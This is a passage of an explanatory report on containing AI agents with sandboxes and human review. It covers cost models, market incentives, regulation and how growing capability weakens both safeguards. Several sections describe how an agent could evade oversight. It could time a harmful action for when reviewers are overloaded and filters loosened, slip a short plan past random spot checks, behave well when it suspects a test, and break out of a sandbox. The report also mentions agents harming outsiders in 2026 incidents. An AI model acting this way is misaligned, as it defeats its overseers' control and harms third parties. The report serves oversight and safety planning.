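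Engineers also have to build and maintain the boundaries. Anthropic reports that containment has taken more of its engineering effort than supervising what agents do. If an engineer who costs the payments company $150,000 a year spends a quarter of their time on the agent's virtual machine, filter list and payment service, the boundaries cost $37,500 a year. They would cost about the same if the agent handled ten times as many invoices.

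The cost of human review rises in proportion to the number of items reviewed. A finance officer who spends two minutes on each of 20,000 invoices a year needs about 667 hours, which costs about $26,700 at $40 an hour.

Waiting costs little in this job, because suppliers are used to it. In software development it can cost more than the reviewer's wages, for a reason known as Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a share s of a job is writing code, the rest is review by a person, and AI makes the writing k times as fast. The whole job then becomes

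1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. The table shows what happens if writing originally took 80% of the time.

| Speed of writing | Speed of the whole job | Share of time spent on review | Further speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 1 | 20% | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 71% | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 96% | 26 times |

The reviewer works at the same pace in every row, but the saving from removing the reviewer grows from modest to enormous.

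The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Infobae's account of the company's October 2026 securities filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If a colleague once needed ten minutes to read an engineer's daily output, reading all of it would now take more than seven and a half hours.

The agents are also expensive to run. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing bills for coding agents. A company that pays this much presumably expects the work to be worth more than that, so it loses a lot if the agents sit idle overnight waiting for approval.

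### How one safeguard undercuts the other

Each approach can also make the other look like a waste of money. In the original payments example, the company expected to lose $10,000 a year with boundaries alone and $1,000 with boundaries and an officer. Adding the officer therefore saves an average of $9,000 a year but costs $26,700. A manager who trusts these figures will cut the review. Anthropic similarly notes that a tight perimeter around Claude Code lets a company relax oversight, and it supplies a container setup in which the agent can run without individual approvals.

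The calculation depends on a guess that one payment in 100,000 goes badly wrong. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the officer saves $90,000 a year and is well worth paying. Even at that higher rate, about one company in seven would go a year without a bad payment and might decide the officer was unnecessary.

### How access grows

Anthropic routinely grants Claude access that it would have refused a year earlier because agents can do work that used to need a person or even a team. In its view, the benefits lost by not using them now outweigh the risk, provided engineers can make the products safe. Anthropic expects to release models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview more widely once defenders have strengthened critical systems and safeguards have improved.

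Raising the daily limit on the payments company's agent from $50,000 to $500,000 can be a sound decision if failures become ten times rarer, because the average loss stays the same. But the worst possible loss still rises tenfold. The company also benefits from the higher limit immediately, but may need years of records to confirm that failures have become rarer.

Organizations can reduce an AI system's access again after an incident, as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did when they restricted internet access in their tests. But interrupting a test is less disruptive than cutting off a product that customers rely on.

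### How AI's share of the work grows

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Claude had written 80% of Anthropic's merged code as of May 2026. The securities filing put Claude's share of code contributions at over 90% in September. These figures alone don't show that people have lost control of the work, since an engineer can decide exactly what a program should do and let Claude write every line.

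Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a more direct measure, the share of AI research and development that AI leads. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work after a person gives a high-level instruction, with that person supervising. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at least collaborative, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

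To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The two models may miss the same things, so the 26% is best treated as an estimate. Still, modest rating errors can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

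People now inspect very little of the agents' activity, according to the same summary. In August, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer.

Google's figures look very different. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and people remained involved even though AI was automating some parts. Decrypt reported in October that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute.

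Google and Anthropic measure different things, so their figures don't necessarily mean that Google keeps much more control. If an engineer directs an agent that writes all the code for a change, Anthropic counts the change as AI-written and Google counts it as human-steered. The 88% also includes very different amounts of involvement, from designing a change to correcting one detail.

Google's position may be changing too. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that agents there now control an undisclosed share of the computing budget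 and choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. The agents have gained access to computing resources and now help decide what research to do, which loosens both containment and the division of work between people and AI.

OpenAI still describes people as central to its research. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail about 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software for running models. For now, people keep part of the work because the agents can't do it, so this division of work protects human control only until the agents improve.

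### Will markets keep people in control?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will be the main reason AI stays under control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Their main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for a lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was one cause of these outcomes.

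But Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because regulators took away its license, so the case supports markets backed by public authority more than markets alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as American steamboat operators and meatpackers did when others bore the harm from accidents. They say these races ended when regulation made companies pay for that harm. They also leave military AI out of their analysis and concede that a very large company could do catastrophic damage before its customers abandoned it.

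In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect competition to have the opposite effect. As AI gets better at choosing investments and suppliers, companies that insist on strict human oversight will decide more slowly and lose business to those that don't. Investors will prefer companies that can grow by copying software instead of training people. Employers must also pay taxes and meet safety standards for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI.

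Kulveit and colleagues think that people may lose their skills before AI can replace them. A company that expects to automate a job has less reason to train anyone for it, and young people have less reason to learn it. If a payments company stops hiring junior clerks, in ten years it may have nobody who can recognize a suspicious invoice. Its approval gate will then catch little, so the company can easily give it up.

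This could happen even if no AI system misbehaves and no manager wants it. Governments could try to protect human roles, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI still made expensive mistakes, companies would have a lasting reason to employ people to catch them.

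The disagreement is largely about what happens when AI becomes reliable. Companies lose money when they make costly errors, so market pressure favors human control as long as people prevent enough of those errors. If a system makes few errors on its own, a company that has removed its reviewers may offer an equally good service at a lower price. The market pressure Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would then still produce well-behaved products, but it would no longer keep people involved in decisions.

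The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their controls after their agents caused harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But much of the damage fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to fail in such cases. Investors don't seem to have been badly frightened. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in November, shortly after disclosing its incidents. Investors may, however, have judged the incidents minor or given the company credit for reporting them.

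### Evidence that would separate the predictions

The most useful evidence would come from tracking errors, costs and market shares over several years at competing companies that give AI different amounts of authority. If companies with weak human control lost customers after expensive failures, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. If they gained customers despite causing at least as much harm as their rivals, that would support Kulveit and colleagues. The comparison should include trades where outsiders bear the damage, because companies have less reason to prevent losses they don't pay for.

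It would also help to know what companies do with a check after a long run without errors. They might keep it and use the reviewers' time on harder cases, or they might shorten it, make it optional and then remove it. A good measure of which is happening would combine the hours of human attention per thousand agent actions, how often reviewers refuse an action, and whether their refusals hold. Counting the people called "AI supervisors" wouldn't distinguish these outcomes.

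Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will spend a growing share of their work controlling AI, so total hours spent on control should rise even if each hour covers more actions. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI will eventually take over much of this work too. Anthropic's figure of 50 human reviews a week is a useful starting point, but it can't show a trend without later figures to compare it with.

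Outsiders can't yet collect most of this evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of how far AI has automated AI research, partly to find out whether oversight can keep pace, which ordinary capability tests don't reveal. Salvaggio illustrates the difficulty with an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with coding. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful because it might help competitors. But the company plans to let independent evaluators from several organizations work inside it with access to internal data, which could make later estimates easier to check.

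### What rules and codes require

Governments can keep a company from dropping its safeguards to gain an advantage, but only if the rules also apply to its competitors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most AI risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of these practices by law.

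The European Union's AI Act is the main binding example. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely.

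Article 14 therefore calls for a task division in which a person can always overrule the AI. It mostly leaves open which steps that person performs, and it doesn't require a sandbox or any other particular boundary. But it does require an approval gate for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. An agent that pays supplier invoices probably falls outside the high-risk categories.

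These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Competition can therefore shape companies' practices for about another year before the first of these duties takes effect.

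American commitments are voluntary and much less specific about safeguards. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

So far this agreement does not specifically call for boundaries or a division of tasks, but the standards could require either. An auditor could test whether a sandbox has no route to the internet, or whether on-call staff have the authority to stop a training run. Both checks would have been useful in 2026. An audit that only confirmed that a written policy existed would have missed both problems.

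In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal, it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around a rule. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The code is mainly a form of alignment, because it requires neither a technical boundary nor a particular division of work. It addresses the persistence with impossible tasks that contributed to the 2026 incidents. A model that reliably followed it would test a sandbox's limits less and would be more likely to leave reserved decisions to people.

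## Choosing and combining the two approaches

In its draft code, Microsoft asks a model to leave some decisions to people. A company that divides work between an agent and its staff but builds no boundary to enforce the division is making much the same request, which works only as long as the agent complies.

### How each approach depends on the other

A company can check whether its division of work is enforced by naming the permission the agent lacks for each step reserved for people. For example, the payment service might accept a release only from the finance officer's login, which the agent can't use. Jenkins and colleagues argue that without explicit limits, an organization can't measure compliance, identify a deviation or decide who was at fault.

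Human oversight also depends on containment. According to Jenkins and colleagues, effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for raising and correcting problems. A company can provide authority and procedures by organizing its staff well. The power to intervene and the information usually depend on containment, because a stop button is useful only if the agent can't disable it, and a log only if the agent can't edit it. Even with containment, a supervisor may see only the final output and miss the earlier tool call that mattered, because it ran on another company's service and that company keeps the logs.

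Containment in turn depends on how work is divided, because a boundary can be tight only if the job inside it needs few permissions. The original payments agent reads email from strangers, has access to every supplier's prices and can write to anyone. Each permission is reasonable for the job, but together they let a stranger send an email that gets the agent to reveal a competitor's prices. A filter would have to tell a proper reply from an improper one, which is hard even for a person. Once the company splits the job so that a clerk sends the replies, the service that reads invoices needs no network connection, and the boundary around it can simply block all network traffic.

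It therefore makes sense to design the job before the boundary. The company lists the steps, notes the permissions each one needs, and looks for combinations that nobody could safely confine. When it finds one, it splits the step or gives part of it to a person.

### A formula for the expected loss

A simple formula shows roughly how much each approach contributes. Suppose an agent takes n actions a year, and each has a chance q of being harmful. People catch a share d of the harmful actions before they take effect. Each one they miss does damage H_in inside the boundary, such as ruined files, and with probability p it also gets through the boundary and does damage H_out outside. Checking costs C a year. The expected yearly loss is

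n × q × (1 − d) × (H_in + p × H_out) + C.

With the invented figures n = 10,000, q = 0.001, H_in = $5,000, H_out = $2 million, p = 0.01, d = 0.9 and C = $20,000, the agent takes ten harmful actions a year. With a boundary and no human checks, d and C are zero and the loss is 10 × ($5,000 + 0.01 × $2 million) = $250,000. With human checks and no boundary, p is 1, and the one harmful action that people miss costs just over $2 million. With both, the loss is $45,000.

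Now suppose the company switches to a more capable model that gets through the boundary 20% of the time (p = 0.2), and nothing else changes.

| Safeguards | Expected yearly loss, p = 0.01 | Expected yearly loss, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $20.05 million | $20.05 million |
| Boundary alone | $250,000 | $4.05 million |
| Human checks alone | $2.025 million | $2.025 million |
| Both | $45,000 | $425,000 |

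The boundary alone is about eight times as good as the human checks alone with the weaker model, but only half as good with the stronger one. The two are equally good when p is about 0.1, so a company that doesn't know whether its sandbox's p is above or below that can't tell which safeguard matters more.

Human checks also become more valuable as the boundary weakens. At p = 0.01 they pay for themselves if people catch more than 8% of harmful actions, and at p = 0.2 they need to catch only about 0.5%. Meeting this low standard doesn't make the company safe. If people caught 13.6% of harmful actions, the rate for testers who saw planted commands, the loss with both safeguards at p = 0.01 would be $236,000, hardly better than with the boundary alone.

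The formula leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the boundary. That cost hardly matters next to a $2 million loss, but the $37,500 a year of an engineer's time in the earlier example would nearly double the $45,000.

### When averages mislead

The formula multiplies average rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent. An agent that chooses when to act breaks this assumption. It might act when the human check and the boundary are both weak, such as when the reviewer is overloaded and somebody has temporarily loosened the network filter.

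Suppose nine of the ten harmful actions are blunders, and people catch all nine. The tenth comes from an agent that has waited for a good opportunity. People miss it, and it has a 10% chance of getting through the boundary, while the blunders have none. People still catch nine actions in ten, and the average chance of getting through is still 1%. But the expected loss is now $5,000 + 0.1 × $2 million + $20,000 = $225,000, five times the $45,000 that the formula gives. Measuring d and p separately, on ordinary errors, would not reveal this difference.

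Random spot checks have a similar weakness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on restricting what AI systems can do, points out that sampling works badly if an AI needs only a few actions to succeed. If people check one action in ten, they have a 99.5% chance of catching a bad habit that shows up in 50 actions, but a harmful plan that takes three actions has a 73% chance (0.9³) of escaping every check. The AI can also take the three actions so close together that the damage is done before anyone responds to a check.

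Averages also mislead when a company can't recover from a loss. With both safeguards and p = 0.01, the yearly chance of a $2 million loss is about 1%. An insurer covering a thousand such companies can treat that as an ordinary cost, but the loss would bankrupt a company with $1 million in the bank. At p = 0.2, that company's chance of bankruptcy is 18% each year and 63% over five years.

Such a company should instead start by setting the highest yearly chance of ruin it will accept, then rule out every arrangement that exceeds that limit and pick the cheapest of the rest. If the limit is one in 1,000 and people catch 90% of harmful actions, p has to be 0.001 or less. If no boundary is that good, the company must either give the agent fewer dangerous actions or not use it. The same reasoning applies when the damage falls on outsiders, who never agreed to the risk and may not be compensated.

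### How capability changes p

The jump from 0.01 to 0.2 was invented, but measurements of AI progress give some idea of how soon such a jump could happen. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

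METR doesn't measure p, so connecting the two takes an assumption. Suppose that a skilled person would need t hours to get through a boundary, and that a model with a horizon of h hours succeeds with probability

p = h / (h + t).

This gives 50% when the two are equal, as the definition requires, and falls as the boundary gets harder to breach. If breaching the boundary would take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, a 27-hour horizon gives p = 1.3%. While p is small, it roughly doubles each time the horizon doubles. At the current pace, the horizon would reach 500 hours in about 15 months, and p would then pass 20%.

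That forecast is rough, and the horizon itself is uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons were much less stable, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. In the example, that would put p today between 0.6% and 3%. Because the pace of change is better established than the current level, a company should plan to measure its boundary again rather than rely on one good test.

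Some critics think the whole trend exaggerates what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolation from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

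These results are good evidence about how soon AI will replace researchers, but they are less reassuring about containment. An employer needs a worker who succeeds nearly every time, while an agent trying to escape a sandbox needs to succeed only once. It can fail 50 times first with little consequence, unless somebody responds to the failures.

Escaping containment is also the kind of task on which models improve fastest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that models are easiest to train on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly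 below" a year earlier. It is easy to check whether an internet connection works, but often hard to check whether an agent did what the user wanted. If this pattern holds, models will get better at breaking boundaries sooner than at judging each other's conduct.

### How capability changes d

As agents get stronger, a reviewer who works just as hard can catch a smaller share of problems, because the agents do more work that the reviewer can't follow and their explanations are more persuasive. Companies increasingly rely on AI monitors for this reason. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers typically have one frontier agent review the actions and written reasoning of another.

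*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that article, uses tests of new models before release to track the properties that such monitoring depends on. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it first warned of the problem in May. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, q looks lower than it is, and the few harmful actions the model does take may differ from those in real use. In that case, the company would have measured d on the wrong examples.

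So p and d probably worsen together as models improve. In the example, if p rises to 0.2 and d falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected loss with both safeguards rises from $45,000 to just over $2 million. It would rise to only $425,000 if just the boundary weakened, and to $145,000 if just the checks did.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can use better models as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports automating AI research partly because more capable systems, if aligned, could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. Some evidence suggests that agents suit parts of this work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, a much higher rate than for complex programming.

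METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how much a newer model helps the person using it. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task unrelated to security. But if security engineers gain as much, a team that delays adopting a new model works at just over half the speed it could.

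Under the formula for p, if the horizon h doubles every 3.6 months, p stays constant only if t doubles just as often, which means making the boundary about ten times as hard to break every year. Fixing flaws one at a time is unlikely to achieve this. Defenders have a better chance with changes that rule out a whole class of attack, such as removing a shared service or proving that a small checking program is correct. Agents already write such proofs, and models improve quickly at checkable work like this.

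Defenders testing a new model can't yet trust it, so they have to guard it with older models or with copies of it, and the copies may share its blind spots or cover for it. The gap between one model and the next may also be growing, if METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the estimate of a doubling is right, a boundary test that used to stay informative for a year is now out of date in six months.

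Keeping up with agents like today's looks possible for a company that patches quickly and keeps its boundaries simple. Keeping up with superintelligence looks doubtful because, as Carlsmith argues, people couldn't foresee or recognize all of its strategies, so hardening an environment against it would probably take superhuman labor that is itself safe to use.

### Removing a hazard or guarding it

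Factory safety engineers rank protections from best to worst: removing the hazard, replacing it with something less dangerous, guards, instructions and training, and protective clothing. Taking an action out of an AI agent's job is removal, a sandbox is a guard, and an approval gate relies mostly on a trained person.

We can test the rule with the loss formula. If the company withdraws only the permissions that could cause harm outside the boundary, H_out is zero. The expected loss is then 10 × $5,000 = $50,000 without any human checks, whatever the value of p. With the weaker model, this is slightly worse than the $45,000 expected loss from guarding the hazard with both safeguards. With the stronger model, it is $375,000 better than guarding. The rule therefore doesn't always pick the cheaper option, but it becomes more reliable as agents become more capable, because only the cost of guarding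 rises.

If the company withdraws actions from the agent, however, it loses whatever they were worth or pays people to do them. With the stronger model, it should withdraw them if that costs less than $375,000 a year. The cost is probably lower than that for a payments agent, since people can keep the few steps that redirect money. A coding agent that can't install software packages may be close to useless, so the company would do better to guard the connection.

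Giving an action to a person also moves the hazard without removing it. Suppose 400 letters a year report new bank details, two of them are forged, and a successful forgery costs $25,000. A clerk paid $40 an hour who spends ten minutes phoning each supplier costs about $2,670 a year, plus $500 in expected losses if the clerk misses 1% of forgeries. An agent that judged the letters by itself would be cheaper if it missed fewer than about 6% of forgeries, and agents may well reach that level. But the average cost doesn't reflect how easily one failure can be repeated. A forger who discovers what deceives the agent can send similar letters in the name of 50 suppliers in one afternoon, whereas deceiving the clerk as often would require 50 separate phone calls to the suppliers' old numbers to go wrong.

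Withdrawing an agent's permission to use a function is also weaker than removing the function. If the payment service can add new accounts but blocks the agent from adding them, an agent that steals the right login regains that ability. If the service has no function for adding accounts, and a clerk enters them on a separate system that the agent's network can't reach, a stolen login for the payment service doesn't let the agent add accounts. This is what factory engineers mean by removal. Somebody also has to check that the removal worked, since Anthropic's testers believed they had removed the internet connection when they had not.

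The rule should therefore apply only if the hazard is really gone and whoever takes over the work is less likely to cause a disaster with it.

### Three jobs compared

How to combine the approaches depends largely on whether people can undo a mistake, whether they can recognize one, how fast the work has to go, and which permissions it needs. Work that moves too fast for a person to approve each step has to rely on boundaries and automatic stops.

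When an agent codes in one repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their history, it works fast, and its mistakes are mostly reversible until somebody releases the code. A sandbox can contain the individual commands, and people can focus on reviewing the finished change. With payments, the money is hard to recover, but suppliers can wait, and an officer has documents to compare. People can therefore provide much more of the protection, as long as the agent cannot release money by itself.

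Testing a model's hacking ability is the hardest of the three, because the developer can't take the hacking out of the job. The developer can still remove the route to outside systems, check that it is gone, and have a monitor stop the run without waiting for a person.

| | Coding in one repository | Paying suppliers | Testing a model's hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | High, because the project keeps earlier versions; low once secrets leak or the code goes into use | High during the two-day hold, low afterwards | High inside the test network, very low if the agent reaches a real system |
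| Checkability | Partial: tests and review catch many errors but miss silent defects | Good for matching documents, poor for detecting a forged record | Good for whether the agent reached its target, poor for what else it tried |
| Speed | Dozens of commands a minute | Days are acceptable | Fast, and often unattended for hours |
| Permissions needed | Read and change one folder, run programs, download approved packages | Read invoices and records, propose payments | Run attack tools against practice targets, with no outside connection |
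| Main protection | A sandbox around every command | An officer who releases payments, with bank details outside the agent's reach | An isolated network that somebody has tested before the run |
| Second protection | Human review before the code goes into use | Payment limits and a hold | An automatic stop, with on-call staff who must approve any restart |
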